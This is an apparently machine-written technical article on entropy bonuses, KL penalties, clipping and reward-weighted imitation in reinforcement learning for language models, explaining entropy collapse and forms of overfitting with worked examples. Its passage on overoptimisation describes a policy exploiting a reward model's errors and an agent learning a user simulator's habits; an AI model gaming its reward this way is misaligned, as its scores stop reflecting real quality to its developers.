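# Entropy bonuses and reward-weighted imitation against overfitting in language-model reinforcement learning

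## Reinforcement learning for language models and the two added losses

Entropy bonuses and reward-weighted imitation are two terms that developers can add to the training objective of a language model during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program or a stand-in for a human judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to language models at scale in 2022, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to improve mathematical reasoning, with a reward that mostly checks the final answer.

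Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a language model's probability on a few ways of answering. The model may then do well only with the reward, problems or simulated user it was trained on. An entropy bonus counteracts this by rewarding spread-out probabilities. Reward-weighted imitation trains the model to reproduce recorded good answers, with more weight on those that earned higher rewards, and could either reduce overfitting or make it worse.

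### Text generation as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it takes the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3 models. A sampler then draws the next token according to these probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. While the model writes a single answer, all the randomness comes from the policy, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. This no longer holds in a conversation, where someone else's words arrive between the model's turns.

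The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that usually arrives once, at the end of the answer $y$. It may come from a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons of answers), from a rule such as "the code passes its tests", or from another language model acting as judge. Training tries to raise the average reward:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one, so policy-gradient methods use the advantage $\hat A$, which is a response's score minus the average score expected for that prompt. If the expected score is 0.4, a response scoring 0.6 has an advantage of 0.2 and its tokens become more likely, while a response scoring 0.3 has an advantage of −0.1 and its tokens become less likely.

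### PPO, GRPO and two limits on change

Sampling long answers is expensive, so developers want several updates out of each batch. Repeating the plain policy-gradient step on the same batch often changes the policy so much that it breaks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. Their algorithm, PPO, tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

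$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.20 and a positive advantage, raising its probability stops improving the objective past 0.24. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping below 0.16. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not cap the ratio itself. Clipping still made a large difference on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Those tests used networks much smaller than a language model.

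PPO estimates the expected score with a second network, the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops that network and compares responses within a group. For each prompt the policy writes $G$ answers, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which every token in that answer shares. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards give no direction for the update. The rest of GRPO, including the clipping, closely follows PPO.

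Clipping compares the policy with itself a moment ago. A policy can take many small permitted steps and still end up far from where it began. The KL penalty addresses this longer drift. It charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

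The sum runs over the possible next tokens $a$ and is zero when the two models assign them the same probabilities. Implementations often estimate the penalty for each sampled token as $\beta(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss; *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$ and 64 answers per question. A penalty that accumulates in the reward may discourage long answers, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out.

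Many recent developers leave out the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert names GLM-5 and the Kimi models among the recipes for tool-using agents without one. He also reports that in his own group's TMax recipe, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on $\beta = 0$.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

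$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the three terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, and the entropy is their sum, 0.80 nats. For probabilities (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the terms are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, and the entropy is 0.15 nats. The entropy is zero when one token has probability 1. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That is 1.10 nats for three tokens and about 11.8 for 128,000.

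The difference between entropies of 0.80 and 0.15 looks modest at one step but compounds quickly over several. If ten steps in a row have the first distribution, the sampler picks the most likely token every time in about 3% of answers, compared with about 74% for the second distribution. A rapid fall in entropy towards zero during training is called entropy collapse.

Training logs usually show the average entropy per token. The entropy of a whole response adds up over its tokens, so a longer response can have more entropy even if the model is no less certain about any single token. Low entropy means that a model's continuations are predictable to the model itself, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, not that they are correct. A model that is confident in a correct proof can have the same entropy as one that is confident in a wrong proof.

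### The combined objective

With both added terms, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\big[w(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the reward objective, in practice its PPO or GRPO version, with or without a KL penalty. The second is the entropy bonus, where $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient and $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The third is reward-weighted imitation, where $\mathcal D$ is a store of recorded responses, $\lambda$ is the imitation coefficient, and $w$ is a weight that grows with a response's reward or advantage. Code that minimises a loss uses the same terms with the signs reversed.

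*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) combines all three parts for game-playing and simulated robotics. The agent makes an ordinary policy-gradient update with an entropy bonus, then several more updates that imitate actions from its own stored experience. Each stored action is weighted by $w = \max(R - V, 0)$, where $R$ is the return the agent got and $V$ is the return it now expects from the same position. Actions that turned out worse than expected get weight zero. This variant is called self-imitation because the agent imitates its own earlier successes.

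Imitation losses for language models differ in their weighting and in the size of their coefficient. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, adds a self-imitation objective to the GRPO objective and gradually raises its coefficient during training. *VAPO* (2025) adds a plain likelihood loss on correct answers with a coefficient of 0.1. Schulman and colleagues included an entropy bonus in the general PPO objective in 2017, and it became standard for games and robots. However, Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, observes that the common algorithms for language models leave it out. Some researchers put the bonus in the reward instead of the loss, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) does.

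The added terms are called "auxiliary" because they aid training but are not its goal. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set to zero, the objective is ordinary reinforcement learning. Auxiliary terms can still change which policy is optimal. Consider one choice between a token with reward 1 and a token with reward 0. Under an entropy bonus, the optimal policy favors the better token by odds of $e^{1/\alpha}$ to 1. It almost never picks the worse token at $\alpha = 0.1$, but picks it 12% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$. Longer training does not remove this effect, because it comes from the objective itself.

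### How a KL penalty differs from an entropy bonus

Both terms resist narrowing, and it is easy to treat them as interchangeable. An identity shows how they are related:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi_\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$, which is large when the policy favours tokens that are unlikely under the reference. Subtracting $\beta$ times the KL therefore penalises text that is unlikely under the reference and rewards entropy, both with weight $\beta$. The entropy term here is the policy's entropy, which changes with every update, whereas in ordinary pretraining it is the entropy of the data, which is constant and drops out of the optimisation.

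The two example distributions make the difference visible. Let the reference be (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and compare four policies, in nats:

| Policy | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.17 |

The entropy bonus is largest for the uniform policy, but the KL penalty is larger for that policy than for the nearly collapsed one. In the last row, the most and least likely tokens have swapped probabilities, which leaves the entropy bonus unchanged but adds 1.17 nats of KL. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution. That is a mild preference among three sensible tokens, but the uniform distribution is a strange reference for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, most of which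 are nonsense at any given point.

A KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out the best policy under this penalty when a reward model has learned from people who disagree. Suppose 80% prefer one answer and 20% another, and the reference model gives both the same probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top of the usual range, the best policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, because the entropy part of the penalty is too weak to offset the reward.

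Their remedy is to give cross-entropy and entropy separate coefficients, which are equal in the usual KL penalty. Adding an entropy bonus $\alpha$ to a KL penalty $\beta$ gives a coefficient of $\beta$ on the cross-entropy and $\alpha + \beta$ on the entropy. If the entropy coefficient reaches 1 in the example, the policy returns to the population's 80–20 split. Slocum and colleagues got their best practical results between equal coefficients and an entropy coefficient of 1, and they note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than theirs. Because the KL penalty contains both terms, recipes that set $\beta = 0$ lose the built-in entropy bonus as well as the pull towards the reference.

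### Three kinds of overfitting

Training reward can rise when a model is really learning, but also when it is overfitting in any of several ways. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change one part of the training set-up and keep the rest the same.

In the familiar kind of overfitting, the model improves on the training problems, or on that style of problem, but the gain does not carry over to others. The basic test for this uses new questions from the same source, and a harder test uses questions from a different source. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and counted all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain; scores rose on those too. A stricter test changes the rules of the task. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate streets from compass directions and then had to follow "left"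 and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, cut it to 1.3%. This result is a reason for caution about any imitation term, although a small auxiliary loss on the model's own successes is much milder than fine-tuning only on someone else's answers.

Overfitting to a learned reward model is called overoptimisation. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score will exploit its errors. Testing on new questions does not reveal this if the same reward model scores the answers. The test is to have people, or a scorer not used in training, score answers to the same questions. Overoptimisation shows up as a training reward that keeps rising while the independent score levels off and then falls. Preventing this is a main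 purpose of the KL penalty, though *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty does not solve the problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Lambert considers rewards that check an answer much less prone to overoptimisation. They can still leave a model overfitted in the other two ways.

The third kind of overfitting is to whatever the model interacts with during training. Training a customer service agent takes far more conversations than people could supply, so a user simulator, itself a language model, plays the customer. The agent can learn that simulator's habits, such as reliably giving an extra hint in response to a certain phrasing. Testers can detect simulator overfitting by keeping the tasks and scoring the same and replacing the simulator with a different one or with real people. *LOGIGEN*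 (2026) ran this test on an agent whose scores held up with its training simulator but peaked and then fell with another company's model. The agent's reward came from comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so a faulty reward model could not explain the drop.

A lower score with a new simulator does not by itself show overfitting, since the new simulator may just be harder. The tester also needs the same agent's score against the new simulator from before training or earlier in training. If the score rose and then fell during training, the simulator's difficulty cannot explain the fall, because it stayed constant.

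## How training narrows a model's output

Entropy falls during reinforcement learning because updates make successful answers more likely, and most of those are answers the model already tended to give. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a feedback loop in which raising the probability of successful answers concentrates the distribution. The model then samples fewer alternatives and produces fewer new successes, so the next updates reinforce an even smaller set. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution the model samples from, only postpones entropy collapse.

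### Which updates lower entropy

A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one token's logit takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they have. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out what a small rise $\varepsilon$ in the logit of token $k$ does to the entropy:

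$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p_k\,(H + \log p_k).$$

Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if it is below. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. The earlier example (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has an entropy of 0.80 nats, which gives a threshold of 0.45. Rewarding the first token sharpens that distribution, and rewarding either of the others flattens it.

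A real policy-gradient step also pushes down the logits of the tokens that the sampler did not pick. With that included, rewarding the first token in the example lowers entropy by 0.14 times the step size, while rewarding the second or third raises it by 0.33 or 0.32 times the step size. The sampler picks the first token 70% of the time, so the changes average to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any distribution when the model trains on fresh samples. To a first approximation, entropy drifts only if a token's probability and its advantage are related.

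Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, expressed this relation as a covariance. The derivation is short. Entropy changes with the logit of token $a$ at the rate $-\pi(a)(\log\pi(a) + H)$. Multiplying by each logit's change and summing gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)\,\Delta z_a = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big),$$

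because the average of $\log\pi(a)$ is $-H$. The plain policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage. The natural policy gradient, a variant that measures steps by how much the probabilities move, changes it by $\eta A(a)$. The second case gives the simplest result:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big).$$

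Suppose, in the same example, answers succeed 60% of the time after the first token and 30% of the time after either of the others. The average is 51%, so the advantages are +0.09, −0.21 and −0.21. The covariance is +0.093, and entropy falls because the update moves probability from the less likely tokens to the one that was already most likely. If the success rates are swapped, the covariance is −0.093 and entropy rises.

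These formulas assume that training can change each logit independently, but in a real network all the logits depend on shared weights. Cui and colleagues therefore checked the result on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single action. The measured covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves. The covariance was large early in training and then shrank, but stayed positive. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's preferred answer is usually right.

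A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) predicted each token's effect on entropy and then trained on only one kind of update at a time. Training on updates predicted to raise entropy kept the model's output varied but weakened its reward. Training on updates predicted to lower entropy improved the reward early, but entropy then fell fast and exploration declined. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from updates that also teach the model, so simply removing them is not a good option.

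Zhang and colleagues also argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because the sampler draws likely tokens more often. Sampling frequency cannot fully explain this, because rare tokens change entropy more when they are sampled, and the two effects cancel unless likely tokens also receive higher rewards.

### Does lost entropy buy performance?

Cui and colleagues proposed that a model's accuracy $R$ on validation problems follows from its entropy:

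$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

The formula implies a maximum accuracy of $b - a$, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.65$, for example, accuracy is 0.32 at 0.5 nats, 0.43 at 0.1 nats and 0.45 at zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

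This is a useful forecast, but it is weaker evidence that gains in accuracy depend on losing entropy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many such pairs. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using an entropy bonus that adjusts itself to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy still rose, averaging 45.4% across five mathematics benchmarks with an entropy of 0.31 nats, compared with 45.0% and 0.018 nats for ordinary GRPO. A model can therefore improve without losing its entropy. But the near-equal scores are also evidence against the idea that losing entropy limited accuracy, at least in this model.

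Cui and colleagues warned that the relation might not be universal, because other models and training data had shown different entropy patterns. Later work supports that warning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy improve both when entropy rose and when it fell, and concluded that neither entropy nor accuracy has a fixed causal effect on the other. The formula is best read as describing ordinary runs in which nobody intervenes on entropy.

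### What makes entropy fall faster

Jin and colleagues also varied the training set-up to find out what causes the fall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem in training and 64 per question in testing. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks. Mean accuracy is the share of all sampled answers that were correct, and pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among $k$ samples, where $k = 64$.

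| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Mean accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| 4 updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| 1 update, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |

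Tokens with positive advantage are the main source of the fall in entropy. Without them, entropy ended about 50 times higher than under ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct answers that the model already gives a very high probability. When those tokens were left out of the updates, entropy rose in all three models tested. This fits the covariance account, since such tokens combine a high probability with a positive advantage. However, learning only from failures gave a lower average pass@64 on two benchmarks outside mathematics, at 44.3% compared with 52.5% for ordinary GRPO.

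Repeated updates on the same batch speed up the fall in entropy. After the first update, the rest of the batch is off-policy, meaning it came from a slightly older version of the model. Going from one to four updates raised the training reward, but it improved mean accuracy on the test problems by less than a percentage point and lowered pass@64 by about three points. Jin and colleagues suggest this may be overfitting. Extra updates amplify whatever change in entropy is already under way. In a set-up where entropy was rising, more updates made it rise faster.

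Less varied training data also leads to lower entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the problems by similarity and compared subsets drawn from the largest groups with random subsets of the same size. The similar problems gave lower entropy at four of the five sizes. The size of the set had a larger effect than similarity. Cutting it from about 17,000 to 616 problems reduced entropy by at least three quarters, while choosing similar problems reduced it by at most a further 18%. With the 616 similar problems, mean accuracy hardly fell, but pass@64 fell by almost five points.

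Some narrowing can happen before reinforcement learning starts. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu found that a coding model's best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481 when the supervised training before it was longer.

### Clipping pushes in both directions

Clipping also affects entropy. Its upper limit lowers entropy, and its lower limit raises it. If the upper limit is a 20% increase in probability, a token with positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.95 never can, because it would need a probability above 1. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks increases for rare tokens, and those increases would have raised entropy.

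The lower limit applies to tokens with negative advantage. Once a token has lost 20% of its probability, the limit stops training from reducing that probability further. Rare tokens again reach the limit more easily. The limit therefore keeps entropy up by preserving alternatives that would otherwise become less likely.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that both effects named in the title occur with high probability when one token dominates the distribution. One token often dominates in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a model with freshly initialised weights, whose probabilities are nearly uniform, clipping had neither effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

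Researchers can use random rewards to study the effect of clipping separately. If a coin flip decides the reward, advantage has no relation to probability, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. But Park and colleagues saw entropy fall in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with both clipping limits at 20%, because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Chen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that entropy rose when they turned clipping off. They criticise the covariance formula for leaving out clipping and the smaller higher-order effects of each update. For a choice between two tokens, they calculate that random rewards without clipping lower entropy on average until the more likely token reaches a probability of about 0.82, and raise it above that.

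Park and colleagues also tested clipping with real rewards and a standard optimiser. They copied a model after its first update and changed only the clipping rule for the second. Enabling the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and enabling the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but a training run makes hundreds or thousands of updates. In full runs, switching off the upper limit left entropy higher than in the baseline, but entropy still fell over time because correct rewards sharpen the model even without clipping.

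Experiments by Jin and colleagues support this. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% left the model with an entropy of 0.54 nats instead of 0.018, while loosening the lower limit by the same amount reduced it to 0.016. Developers can therefore use the limits to control entropy, although most originally chose them for stability.

### What the model loses

The first loss is variety in the model's answers. Jin and colleagues trained four versions of the model with different entropy coefficients, one negative to reward low entropy, and measured how many of the short word sequences in each version's answers were unique. This measure rose and fell with entropy (average rank correlation 0.88).

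Less variety can reduce pass@k even while mean accuracy improves. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including a correct answer. If training reduces the success rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to 6%, while mean accuracy on the problem drops by only 4.9 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, GRPO with four updates per batch raised mean accuracy from 43.8% to 72.1%, but pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8%.

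Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a smaller model with 15 combinations of clipping limits. Higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to mean accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, while mean accuracy stayed at about 38%. The scores varied by almost three points between repeated runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

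Variety also matters during training, because under GRPO a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a prompt gets no training signal from that prompt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found that models tend to explore different lines of reasoning in high-entropy passages, so a general fall in entropy may remove the steps that could help a model correct a mistake.

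Training also worsens calibration. A well-calibrated model gives its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally did so before training. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, the probabilities of correct and wrong answers had both risen and the gap between them had shrunk. This effect was strongest with the negative entropy coefficient and weakest with the largest positive one, which suggests that entropy collapse contributes to overconfidence, though the coefficient may also have changed other things about the model.

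### When low entropy does no harm

Learning a task should concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so some loss of entropy is a sign of learning. For example, Jin and colleagues trained models only on mathematics but also tested them on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had an entropy of 0.018 nats and solved 12.4% of the coding problems on average, while the one trained with a higher upper clipping limit had an entropy of 0.54 nats and solved 5.9%. The test used the models' unsharpened probabilities, and one badly chosen token can break a program, which may explain part of the difference.

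Near-zero entropy does not always ruin accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH500 when they always picked the most likely token. This way of choosing tokens makes no use of variety, so the scores do not measure whether the models could still find alternative solutions.

Whether sharpening helps also depends on which answers the model is already most likely to give. Chen and colleagues trained three models with random rewards and clipping, which lowers entropy without teaching the model which answers are right. On past problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, the stronger QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved steadily in the early passes through the data, while the accuracy of the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little gain over 20 passes. Chen and colleagues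 explain that concentrating probability helps a model whose most likely answers are mostly correct, but can reinforce the errors of a model whose most likely answers are wrong.

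## The entropy bonus and why it often fails on long text

Shen traces the entropy bonus to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. A3C, a 2016 algorithm known for learning Atari games, included the bonus in its loss, and PPO adopted it a year later. Soft actor-critic, a 2018 algorithm for tasks such as robot control, made entropy part of the agent's goal, which is to maximise the sum of reward and entropy over a whole episode.

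The idea worked well in those settings. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, note that soft actor-critic beat other methods on many standard tests of simulated movement. Researchers usually attribute this to better exploration, a smoother optimisation problem, and behaviour that copes better with disturbances.

But the bonus also fails on some control tasks. Zhang, Chang and Gao trained a simulated four-rotor drone to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned this quickly under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where PPO could succeed. They attribute the failure to moments when only a narrow range of actions works. In a small example of how entropy can then mislead the agent, the agent first chooses between two states. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn a reward of 1 and all others earn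 −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

With an entropy coefficient of 1, and ignoring a slight discount on later rewards, the good state is worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 to the agent. The agent must act so precisely there that its entropy is −1.61, since entropy can be negative for continuous actions. The bad state is worth −1 + 0.69 = −0.31, because the agent can act at random there. Soft actor-critic learned to choose the bad state, which is better under the combined objective, and PPO learned to choose the good one. Text also has many positions where only one or two tokens will do, such as the next digit in a calculation.

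### What the bonus does to each token

With a coefficient $\alpha$, the bonus changes the logit of token $i$ in proportion to

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -\alpha\,p_i\,(\log p_i + H).$$

The entropy bonus raises every token whose probability is below $e^{-H}$, the threshold Wang and colleagues derived, and lowers every token above it. The bonus depends only on the probabilities, so it treats a misspelling and a good alternative the same way if the model assigns them equal probability.

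Suppose three sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability in the proportions 7:2:1, and 150,000 nonsense tokens share the other 0.1% equally. The entropy is 0.82 nats and the threshold is 0.44, so the bonus pushes down only the first token. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the upward push is 0.158 on the second token, 0.148 on the third and about 0.0000001 on each nonsense token. Together the nonsense tokens receive 0.018, which is almost 6% of the total upward push, although they have only 0.1% of the probability.

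In this example, most of the push still goes to sensible alternatives. But at a position where one token has 99.9% of the probability and every other token is nonsense, the entire upward push goes to nonsense. Park and colleagues found that such one-sided positions are common in a small Qwen model.

The bonus's effect also depends on where it enters the objective. In a PPO-style loss, it flattens the distribution at each position the model reaches. In soft actor-critic, earlier actions also get credit for later entropy, which is why the agent in the two-state example moved to a state where it could act at random. A language model trained that way could increase its bonus by writing text that almost anything can follow.

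### The best policy under a bonus

For a single choice with reward $r_i$ for token $i$ and average reward $\bar r$, the reward and the bonus together change the logit in proportion to

$$p_i\,\big[\,r_i - \bar r - \alpha(\log p_i + H)\,\big].$$

The policy stops changing when the bracket is zero for every token. Then $r_i - \alpha\log p_i$ is the same for all tokens, which gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

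The table shows how much probability the best policy gives the one right token when that token has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The first case has nine wrong alternatives, roughly as in an Atari game, and the second has 150,000, roughly as in a language model.

| Coefficient | 9 wrong actions | 150,000 wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.07 | over 99.9% | 91% |
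| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.005% |

Doubling the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 makes almost no difference in the game, but in the language model it turns a nearly perfect policy into one that is wrong 87% of the time. This happens because the coefficient is inside an exponential, and the right token's advantage, $e^{1/\alpha}$, has to outweigh the number of wrong tokens. The two are equal at $\alpha = 0.084$. A developer who tunes the coefficient to just below that value gets a good policy, but a small change in the size of the rewards is enough to spoil it.

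Language-model experiments mostly use much smaller coefficients, often between 0.0001 and 0.01, which would be harmless by this calculation. But the calculation covers only one token, and the reward usually arrives once per answer, while the bonus applies at every token. If exactly one answer of $T$ tokens is right and the bonus adds up over the tokens, the optimal policy gives the right answer half the probability at $\alpha = 1/(11.9\,T)$, which is 0.0026 for 32 tokens and 0.00016 for 512. Real questions have many acceptable answers, which raises these limits, and training usually stops long before the policy reaches the optimum.

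### Many possible answers, few good ones

Shen turned this into a general bound. Let $N$ be the size of the vocabulary, $T$ the maximum length of an answer, $K$ the number of best possible answers, and $\epsilon$ the size of the gradient that remains when training stops. With an entropy bonus, the policy's reward falls short of the best possible reward by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\alpha C} + \alpha\,(T\log N - \log K),$$

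where $C$ depends on the policy. Without a bonus, the limit is $\epsilon/C'$, where $C'$ grows with the probability the policy gives to the most likely of the best answers.

The bonus helps through the first term. When $\epsilon$ is small, $\epsilon^2$ is much smaller, so the bonus can speed up the last part of training. Shen also proves that the gradient of the ordinary reward objective is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy with no entropy left cannot learn anything more.

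The second term, which Shen calls the entropy bias, is the bonus's drawback. It compares the number of possible answers with the number of good ones, both on a logarithmic scale, and grows as the vocabulary gets larger, answers get longer and good answers get rarer. A smaller coefficient reduces the bias but increases the first term. Board games and simulated robots have at most hundreds of actions and steps, so the bias can stay small there while the bonus still helps.

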